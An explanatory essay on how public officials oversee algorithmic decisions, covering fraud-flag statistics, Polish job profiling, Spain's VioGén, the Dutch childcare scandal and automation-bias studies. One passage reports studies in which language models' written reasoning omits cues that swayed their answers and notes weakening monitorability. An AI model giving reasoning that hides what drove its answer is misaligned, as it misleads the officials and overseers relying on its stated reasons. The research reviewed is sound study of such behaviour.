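In Marchetti's second version, the university gives the computer the same three figures and its records of past admissions. The software uses these to work out which applicants to prefer. It may draw on anything in the records, including sex, home region or ethnicity, and the programmers can't follow how it combines them.

The official can still compare Anna's grade with her certificate. But past admissions decisions are now input data too, and the official has no document for checking whether an earlier committee was right to reject an applicant.

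The comparison with the law largely fails because there are no weights to read. An official could enter Anna's and Bruno's details and see who ranks higher. With the formula, that one comparison gives the exchange rate between grades and difficulty for every applicant. With the model, the result holds only for these two, and the rate may be different for people with weaker test results or from another region. A statistician could use thousands of such comparisons to build a picture of the model's behaviour, but it would still have gaps.

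Recalculating the output doesn't show whether it is right either. The official can run Anna's file again and get the same number, but this only shows that the computer is consistent. There is no written rule to check the number against.

The official can still read Anna's file and form a view of her. But if the model ranks her low and the official thinks she is excellent, the official can't tell whether the ranking is based on something relevant, meaningless or unlawful, and so has no way to weigh it against their own view.

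This leaves the official to depend mostly on the model's reliability, which is harder to measure than it looks because the "correct" answer in the training data is whatever earlier committees decided. A model that reproduces 95% of their decisions also reproduces their prejudices. If they mostly admitted men, Marchetti notes, the system may come to treat being male as an advantage, even at a university that is trying to admit more women. Testing the model against how well students later did would be better, but the university has no such results for the applicants it rejected.

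Reliability can also change. In *Public Officials and the Design of Algorithms*, Costantino reports a study of predictive policing that listed the assumptions behind such tools, including that the future is like the past and that the variables left out don't matter. A reform of school grading would make the first assumption false for the admissions model. An official who knows schools would foresee this problem, perhaps sooner than the developer.

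Marchetti overstates the problem when she concludes that machine learning is too unpredictable for anyone, even the developer, to supervise or correct. Some learned models are short formulas, which an official could read as easily as the one above, though the university would have to defend weights that nobody chose. She also recommends that experts validate a system before an administration uses it, which assumes that they can learn something about its behaviour from outside. Validation covers the system as a whole, but the official has to sign an individual decision about Anna.

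A rule that people can read may still not give a sensible result. When the pandemic stopped school exams in 2020, England's exams regulator calculated final grades with an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. Anyone who knew a strong pupil at a weak school could see that those results were a poor guide to that pupil's grade. According to Marchetti, about 40% of the grades came out lower than teachers had predicted, and pupils from state schools and poorer backgrounds suffered most. The government went back to the teachers' grades.

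### A fraud flag that is "95% accurate"

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 650 flags, 160 are right, or about 25%. Yet the supplier could truthfully call the system 95% accurate. It leaves 95% of honest claims alone, and it classifies 94.7% of all claims correctly. (Software that never flagged anybody would classify 98% correctly.)

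An official who takes 95% to be the chance that a flagged claimant is committing fraud will expect to find nearly 620 frauds among the 650 flags. They will probably treat a missing document as confirmation and dismiss a reasonable explanation as an excuse. If they find nothing wrong in a file, they may conclude that they haven't looked hard enough. They may suspect that a colleague who clears three out of four flagged claimants is careless, although about that many are honest. If the office suspends payments to everyone who is flagged, 490 honest people will lose their money.

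The flags are still worth checking even though most of them are wrong. A flagged claim is about 12 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one, and the office can find 160 of the 200 frauds by reading 650 files. A flag is therefore a good reason to open a file, but it doesn't justify refusing the claim.

The 25% depends on how common fraud is among the claims the software screens. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the same system would raise 1,600 correct flags and 400 false ones, so 80% of its flags would be right. The official therefore has to know the fraud rate, and can't learn it by reading the code.

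An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of claimants. A 5% error rate for honest claims might combine 20% for 800 self-employed claimants with less than 4% for the other 9,000. An official checking a self-employed claimant's file would need the 20% figure, which they will have only if somebody has measured the error rate for that group separately.

HMRC knew its success rate. In the pilot, it found that 61% of the claims it enquired into were ineligible, and it took this as support for suspending payments at once. The other 39% also had their payments suspended. To decide what to do with such a statistic, an authority also needs to know how much harm a wrong suspension does and how quickly somebody puts it right.

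### What explanations can and cannot give

When people can't read a model, its developers often supply an explanation with its output. Palma (2022), in *Gli algoritmi dell’amministrazione pubblica e l’amministrazione pubblica degli algoritmi*, distinguishes explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of the reasons and variables behind a specific decision. From a general explanation, the official might learn that the admissions model uses grades, tests and past admissions. For Anna's decision, a tool might report that her grade raised her score and her home region lowered it.

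A non-specialist can act on such a list. If it includes home region, the official should stop and ask whether the university may use that information. If it shows a grade of 8.5, the official has found a data error.

But the list doesn't show that the score is right. Many of these tools work by varying the inputs and watching how the output changes, so the list only approximates the model and can miss a factor or divide the credit arbitrarily between two related ones. It also doesn't explain why a factor matters. Home region, for example, may be standing in for income or ethnicity. An official who sees "grade, test, school" can tell that the model used sensible information, but can't conclude from this that the model used it well.

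Predicting a decision is also different from justifying it. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reproduces an advisory opinion that the District Court of The Hague cited in its 2020 ruling on a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. According to the opinion, an algorithm may predict fairly accurately how a court case will end, but it doesn't do so on the merits of the case and so can't support its prediction in a legally sound way. The opinion also states that an authority can't properly justify actions based even partly on such a system. That seems right when the score itself is decisive, but it goes too far when a flag only prompts an investigation, because the official's own findings can then supply the reasons.

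Palma describes a more optimistic view, in which the statement of reasons can refer to the source code and the mathematical model. A court would first use the model's margin of error to check whether the decision matches the model's results, and then ask whether the model fits the facts of the case. An official could check in the same order, but the first check only shows that somebody followed the model. The second is harder and requires the official to know the facts of the case.

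Many language models, the systems behind chatbots, write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text looks much like an official's own statement of reasons, but it can omit things that influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested this by planting misleading cues in questions, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews their study, reports that the cues swayed the answers but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

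Models trained specifically to reason are more faithful on this measure, but Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that they disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes some written reasoning as justification for an answer that was already settled. An official can test for this by asking for the answer without any reasoning. If the answer is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary. Waiting for newer models may not help, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

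These experiments used exam-style questions with planted cues, so the 20% shouldn't be read as a rate for benefit files. But suppose a file contains a colleague's note saying "looks like another refusal", and the model recommends refusal, citing the applicant's income. The experiments show that the official can't conclude from this reasoning that the note played no part. If the official can rerun the model without the note, they can see whether the recommendation changes.

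The model's text can still be useful as a draft argument. The official can check the income against the documents and the limit against the law. If the argument holds up, it is a good reason for refusal, however the model arrived at it. But these checks cover only what the model wrote. If the text leaves out a document in the applicant's favour, the official will find it only by reading the file, which the model was probably meant to make unnecessary.

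### Why not trust software as officials trust doctors?

Officials lawfully rely on work they couldn't redo. A planning officer accepts an engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand, and INPS decides on benefits after its medical-legal centre has assessed how much care somebody needs. Nobody expects these officials to have studied engineering or medicine. It seems inconsistent to demand that they understand a model before relying on it, particularly if it makes fewer mistakes than a doctor.

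Costantino gives some support to this objection. He observes that experts have always made predictions for public bodies, such as police officers about crime and social workers about mistreatment, and he considers algorithmic prediction much better than theirs. Few of those experts could have written down the rule they followed.

The usual reply is that a doctor is a named person who gives reasons, answers questions and is accountable for the opinion. All of these points are true, but some matter more than others.

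A doctor's reasons help an official check a diagnosis less than they seem to. An official without medical training can't judge whether the diagnosis is right, and doctors too may decide by instinct and find the reasons afterwards. The official can check whether the report concerns the right person, is recent, rests on an examination and answers the question that the law asks. A report that a patient has arthritis, for example, doesn't establish that they need constant help. The official could make much the same checks on a well-documented system. But a doctor's reasons also allow a second doctor to examine the same patient and disagree, and running the same model twice doesn't provide that independent check.

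Being able to ask questions matters more. If a claimant mentions an operation that the report overlooked, the official can go back to the doctor, who can take it into account. A scoring model can't use a fact that isn't among its inputs. A language model will accept the new fact and answer questions about it, but if the official asks why it gave its first answer, the reply is more text of the kind that Turpin and Chen tested.

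Accountability matters mainly because it influences how people act before a decision is made. A doctor who may lose their licence has a reason to be careful and to admit when a case is outside their field. A system's supplier can accept a similar risk by contract if the administration asks for it. Penalties cannot make the software itself more careful, and it will score an unusual case without flagging it unless somebody has built in a warning.

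Officials also have some idea of how people go wrong, for example that a busy doctor may copy last year's report. Costantino quotes the entrepreneur Rand Hindi, who says that artificial intelligence makes fewer mistakes than humans do, but also makes some that humans wouldn't have made. An official who looks for human mistakes in a model's output may therefore miss the mistakes the model made, even if there are fewer of them.

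The analogy with experts shows that officials don't have to be able to reproduce an output before they adopt it, but not that they can treat a system as they would a doctor. A laboratory test is probably a better comparison. People rely on blood tests without understanding the chemistry because somebody has measured how often the test is wrong and for which patients. Even then, the result usually goes to a doctor, who knows how common the disease is and what else could explain a positive result. In HMRC's pilot, experienced staff with access to the payroll records filled the doctor's role for the travel data.

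## How often do officials simply confirm what the system says?

In some public systems, officials confirm nearly every output. Polish job counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles that a computer assigned to unemployed people. Spanish police keep about 95% of the risk scores they get for women who report violence by a partner. These figures aren't proof that officials approve outputs without checking them, because officials have very little to correct when a system is nearly always right.

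### What an override rate can show

The *override rate* is the share of all outputs that officials change or reject. The *error detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that they notice and correct. An office can usually count overrides from its logs, but to calculate the error detection rate, it also has to know which outputs were wrong, including those nobody questioned.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Officials override ten outputs, five of them wrong. The override rate is 1% and the error detection rate is 10%. If the officials correct the five wrong outputs but replace the five correct ones with wrong decisions, the office still ends up with 50 wrong decisions, as many as if nobody had checked.

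The table compares this office (A) with two others that also handle 1,000 outputs each.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Errors corrected | Override rate | Error detection rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1% | 10% | 50 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1% | 100% | 0 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 140 |

Offices A and B override their software at the same rate, but B corrects every error while A misses nearly all of them. Office C seems the most independent of its software but makes by far the most mistakes.

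Some regulators nevertheless treat frequent agreement as a warning sign. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that under European and British data protection guidance, decisions count as fully automated if officials agree with the system too often. This test would raise suspicion about office B but not office C. Green objects that an authority should repair or stop using a system that officials often need to override.

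The override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors officials can have corrected. If 5% of outputs are wrong and officials override 1%, they can't have caught more than a fifth of the errors, even if every override was right. So once someone has shown by other means that the system is often wrong, a low override rate is strong evidence that the officials' checks are inadequate.

To measure error detection directly, an office could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of confirmed cases again without seeing the system's output. It could also plant known errors in test files. Both methods work well for questions with a right answer, such as whether an applicant is 80, but less well for predictions. If 10% of the people with a certain low risk score commit another offence, those offences alone don't make the score wrong. An official has missed an error only if something in the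 file, or something they could easily have found out, should have changed the assessment.

### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. The software filled in eight of its 24 questions from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 after an interview. About a third of the unemployed went into the third profile, and most job centres had hardly anything to offer them.

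Counsellors could change the result. According to labour ministry figures from 2015, cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, but they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. These figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two.

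Good software doesn't explain this low rate. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses. The study doesn't give an error rate for individual profiles, but if even one profile in 20 was wrong, counsellors corrected at most about 12% of the errors.

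Counsellors confirmed the profiles despite their doubts about the system. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. (GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) repeats the 44% figure but attributes it to staff instead of job centres.) *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that frontline staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it.

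Staff worked around the system instead. The questionnaire's 22 reasons why somebody might find it hard to take up work did not include homelessness. One counsellor recorded a homeless person's difficulty as "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and as poor self-presentation if she thought it was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the scoring would have produced. The unemployed person couldn't see which answers the counsellor ticked and had no right of appeal.

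These choices affect the profile but don't count as overrides. A counsellor who knows roughly how the scoring works can choose answers that produce the result they want and still be recorded as agreeing with the computer. So the 0.58% override rate understates counsellors' influence. It may not understate how many errors they corrected, since a counsellor who steers a homeless person into the profile that gets the least help may be making the result worse.

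Even the official reason for overriding had little to do with software errors. The ministry's handbook told staff they could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between an unemployed person's attitude and their answers, because the ministry worried that people would lie to get more help. Some of the 0.58% may therefore be cases in which a counsellor doubted the applicant's answers rather than the software's result.

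Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the legal basis of the scheme in 2018, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

### Risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes a version in which an officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". This level determines how much protection the police provide.

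Legal writers often quote the finding that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. For example, Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, attributes it to an audit by Eticas, a Spanish foundation that examines algorithms. But Eticas had no access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, so it predates the 2019 version of the questionnaire that the audit describes. In *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times story published in The Star, Spanish officials also say that police accept the scores about 95% of the time. They may have made a new count or repeated the old figure.

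Eticas also reports in one passage that officers keep the score in 95% of cases, and in another that 95% of officers chose not to alter it. These two measures can differ widely. In the Polish figures, about half of the counsellors had changed a profile, even though more than 99% of profiles stayed as they were.

According to Eticas, officers could raise a score but never lower it, so the 5% override rate includes only increases. This rule is sensible if the main fear is leaving a woman unprotected, but it prevented officers from correcting scores they thought were too high. The records would count those cases as agreement.

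An officer might also accept a score as correct and still think the woman was in danger. When the designers set the thresholds between levels for an earlier version, they tried to limit missed cases, but they also wanted the share of women at each level to match the resources available for protection. A rating of "low" therefore partly meant that a woman's risk was low compared with that of the other women the police had to protect.

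The most serious evidence of errors comes from homicides. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of these deaths and found that the system had scored 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo, relying on a website that cited the newspaper, reports the figure as 55 of 247. This mistake lowers the share from 56% to 22% because it counts the women outside the review as if they had scored higher.

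For comparison with the 56%, Eticas reports that 87% of active cases in 2021 were in the two lowest levels. If the reviewed deaths are even roughly typical, women who were later killed were less likely than others to have a low score, so the scores carried some information. The review doesn't establish in how many of the 55 cases an attentive officer would have had grounds to raise the level. Judging the officers' checks would require that number, and the override rate can't replace it.

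Spain has since changed the system. VioGén 2 began operating in October 2024 and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). Sanz Gallardo explains that the reform abolished the "no risk" category and required officers to collect more information about the woman's circumstances. The official *Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén* (2026) list four levels, each with compulsory protection measures. The 95% in the 2026 article comes from a source published in 2014, so it can't show whether officers now question the scores more often.

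Catalonia's prisons have a similar tool, RisCanvi, which estimates risks such as a prisoner reoffending or breaking the conditions of release. In 2021 the newspaper La Vanguardia reported that staff departed from the algorithm's assessment in 3.2% of cases. As in the other two systems, staff supply many of the answers the software uses to calculate the risk. They may often agree with the result because it reflects what they have just entered. That explanation is fairly innocent, but it means their agreement isn't an independent second opinion. If they have misjudged a prisoner's attitude, for instance, the mistake will affect both the score and their view of it.

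### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In all of these systems the official at least saw the questions, but staff at the Dutch tax authority had less information. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model, called the risk classification model, to pick out applications for childcare benefit that might be wrong or fraudulent. (This was not the system that the District Court of The Hague ruled on in 2020.) Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

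One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who had known this could have asked what nationality had to do with the cost of a nursery. But officials had only a warning and an ordinary file. They could search the file for problems and easily find a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, but they had no way to discover that the warning itself was baseless.

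An override is hard to define in such a case because the flag led an official to check the parents' file but did not itself refuse the benefit. The official then decided whether the parents had broken the rules. If the official found a small irregularity, the authority would count the flag as a success, although it might have found similar irregularities in many unflagged files.

The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or ordered them to repay benefits, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause. The authority also reclaimed a whole year's benefit for minor mistakes, a practice the highest administrative court accepted until 2019. An official who carefully checked each file against the rules as the authority then understood them could still have ruined a family. But because the reasons were missing, the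 reviewing staff had almost no way to catch one error, the use of nationality.

### Experiments on following advice

Figures from real cases rarely show what an official would have decided without the system. Experiments can show this, because researchers can give similar people the same case with different advice or none.

For *The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgment* (2019), Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo recruited participants online, gave them short descriptions of real defendants, and asked them to predict who would commit another crime. Some participants also saw a score attributed to COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts use. The scores did not reliably make people's predictions more accurate. When the researchers varied the score, participants' estimates moved towards it. This is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

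Anchoring also makes the override rate harder to interpret. Suppose an official would have put a defendant's risk at 3 out of 10, but the software suggests 8 and the official settles on 6. An administration that counts changes would record an override, perhaps even as proof of independent judgment, although the software doubled the official's estimate. The participants in this experiment weren't judges, and they had a paragraph about each defendant instead of a hearing and a case file, so they had little reason to be confident in their own estimates. The experiment is therefore better evidence that scores can influence people's judgments than of how much they influence judges.

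Advice can also change what people pay attention to. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. When shown a risk assessment, they gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge who rejects the score's recommendation might still have thought about the case mainly in terms of risk.

Research on automated aids has long documented automation bias. Green distinguishes between two forms, failing to act because the system raised no alert and following advice that other evidence contradicts. The first is probably the more common danger in benefit offices, where nobody has any reason to open a file the system hasn't flagged.

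However, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that did not find that people deferred to algorithms more than to human advisers. In the first, 605 participants made a personnel decision about teachers. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

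The second study, with 904 participants, replicated this result and tested for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The researchers varied whether the negative prediction concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority. Participants followed the advice more readily when it matched the stereotype, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from a machine or a person.

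The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. The experiment ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from the general participants, and these studies do not show it in officials.

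The studies also don't show that officials check algorithms well. They compared how people respond to a machine's advice and to a person's, so somebody who accepts both without thinking would show no automation bias on this measure. Public bodies have always had officials who sign whatever the expert sends them, and the studies are consistent with officials treating software the same way.

### Seconds per case and the price of disagreeing

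Mental bias does not easily explain the Polish counsellors' behaviour, since so many of their offices thought the system was useless. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research has concentrated on cognitive limits and neglected the setting in which staff work. Her study of the Polish job centres identifies factors in policy, organisation, professional practice and technology that shape how staff oversee a system.

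Lack of time was the most obvious problem. In December 2014, the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes. Counsellors skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. Many held the interviews in shared offices, where an unemployed person might not want to mention an addiction or a criminal record.

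With 234 people per counsellor, a half-hour interview with each would have taken 117 hours, or about three working weeks, on top of helping people find work. The ministry introduced the interviews without improving staffing, so a counsellor who took the check seriously would have had to neglect other work.

Disagreeing also took more work than agreeing. A counsellor who accepted the profile could go straight to the next person. To change it, they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning in green that it registered all changes. Staff told researchers that they feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. (Costantino describes the wider pattern, in which following the machine feels safer to the official, as "defensive administration".)

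If writing a justification for changing a profile takes five minutes, it roughly doubles the time for a case. A counsellor who is 60% sure that a profile is wrong may reasonably accept it, particularly if the unemployed person won't notice. Nobody asks the counsellor to justify accepting a wrong profile. INPS's rule on forcing a check and the Italian rule on departing from the case officer's findings have a similar imbalance.

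Asking officials to explain why they depart from the system's output discourages favouritism, and the explanations could show developers where the system goes wrong. The problem is that officials who confirm the output don't have to explain their decision. An administration could also ask for a sentence on confirmed outputs, but with four minutes per case, officials would mostly write the same sentence every time.

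Targets can add to the pressure. The Polish reform gave extra money to job centres with better results, some of which they could pay out as staff bonuses, and staff responded by directing help towards the people most likely to find work. A job centre rewarded this way has little reason to move someone who is hard to place out of the third profile, because that person would become eligible for more help and might well lower the centre's success rate.

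The evidence on workload is thinner for VioGén. Eticas cites an observation from 2020 that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their work, but gives no figures. Critics quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* say that some officers rely on the result blindly, and blame a lack of education in gender-based violence.

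In a guide to human oversight, the EU's data protection supervisor examines the assumptions that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system (EDPS (2025)). Counsellors in Poland formally had both, but using the override button took time and attracted attention.

### Officials who do overrule the system

Officials who often reject a system's outputs can still accept many wrong ones. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed the London police's trials of live facial recognition. The system produced 42 matches between passers-by and a watch list that the researchers could assess. Officers rejected 16 of these as not credible, an override rate of 38%. They decided to stop the other 26 people but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejections were right, the officers caught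 only 16 of the 30 known errors. Green cites the same trials as evidence that police judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

American judges also regularly depart from algorithmic advice. Green reviews evidence from several jurisdictions where judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. In some places, judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. This looks similar to the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found among their general participants.

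Green concludes that people usually override algorithms for the worse. The finding about race is hard to defend on any view. The high rate of detention is more debatable, because a judge may know something about a defendant that the score leaves out, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The judges plainly weren't just confirming the scores, but that alone didn't make their decisions better.

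The best evidence that officials can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate with the help of a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova could later calculate the correct scores and identify which ones had been wrong. The Polish and Spanish figures don't include a record of which outputs were wrong.

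*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something else in the case.

A hotline worker has heard the caller's account and can look up the family's history in the county's records, much of which also goes into the score. An experienced worker may therefore notice if a family with several earlier reports gets an oddly low score. The fault also produced errors that were especially easy to notice, because the scores no longer fitted the families' data. If the model had been working as designed but had always underrated a certain kind of danger, the staff would have had no correct scores for that danger to compare with, and might have come to regard the low ones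 as normal.

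## Does more expertise make officials better at catching errors?

Specialists usually catch more of a system's errors than beginners do. But in experiments they still accept many wrong outputs and reject many correct ones, and in some studies experience makes little difference. This is a problem for any law that relies on a competent official to correct the system's errors. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that such laws may do more harm than good.

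### Green's case against human oversight

Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He thinks none of these approaches works. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "confirm". Discretion protects people only if officials override the right outputs, and he finds they mostly don't.

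None of the seven documents defines "meaningful", but Green finds three conditions in them. The official must be able to disagree with the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. The freedom to disagree has the same weakness as discretion. Explanations, which are the usual way to help people understand a system, can make them trust wrong outputs more. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check.

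Green also gives a general reason to expect oversight to fail. An authority usually adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. This is harder than their previous job, because they have to judge predictions that are better than their own, often without knowing how the system made them.

Green also objects that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He argues that if the court doubted COMPAS, it should have examined the tool instead of trusting judges to correct it.

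The official also becomes a convenient person to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify in writing any use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions before that use began. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide mostly or entirely alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide. In all other cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved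 their decisions.

Wherever people and software work together, the agency would have to show beforehand that staff can oversee the algorithm, ideally through experiments first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly proposed human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm.

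This scheme would leave more to software than Italy's Council of State allows. Assigning teachers by fixed criteria takes little discretion, so in Green's view reliable software could do it almost alone, but the court requires a person who is able to refute the result. The scheme is also expensive. A ministry could run the experiments, but a small town probably couldn't. The town might use another authority's results, although Green notes that people's reactions to a tool depend on local details.

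### Does knowing the subject help?

Green's evidence dates from before 2022, and much of it comes from laypeople. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. All four tested specialists on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. The few of the nine that tested specialists on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. Thirteen studies aren't many, but they suggest that experiments with laypeople exaggerate how badly officials would do.

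Some of the clearest figures on whether experience helps people catch errors come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being given suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

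| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital with a good system might see little difference between its beginners and its veterans. When the suggestions were wrong, the veterans were correct more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got over half of the ratings wrong.

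Experience helped much less in a study closer to benefits work. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 45 difficult questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme, to 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits, who help people apply but don't decide claims. Some answered alone. Others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had deliberately made each suggestion right or wrong. On easy questions, caseworkers got 75% right without a suggestion and only about 30% with a wrong one. Many evidently gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

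Caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly related to their performance. They said they followed about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (0.04). They also rejected good advice, and those with a perfect chatbot still got 35% of hard questions wrong.

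The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the experiment partly tested memory. In an office, caseworkers could check a suggestion in the policy manual, but they would first have to doubt it. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, the developer's own report on the project, Chen, Esposito and colleagues emphasise the gains for newer staff. Those gains are compatible with poor error detection, since beginners have the most to gain from correct answers and may be no better at recognising wrong ones.

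Experts can also trust a machine too little. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 Danish family doctors a diagnostic signal, presented as either an AI prediction or an equally accurate dipstick urine test. The doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found the opposite problem when education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as AI-generated. People can evidently be experts in medicine or teaching without knowing how far to trust a particular machine.

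People's own sense of how well they know a subject is also a poor guide to whether they will catch errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, participants who felt familiar with the subject did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Digital literacy and scepticism about the chatbot helped. So an authority shouldn't select reviewers by how well they think they know the subject.

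### Does knowing the system help?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, cadets had an estimated 8.3% probability of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the public.

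West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped them avoid following wrong advice. Their data support this only weakly. Participants who knew more about AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, and the cadets differed from the public in other ways that could explain their results. They earned course credit, took the survey three years later, and were much better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds. Although the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

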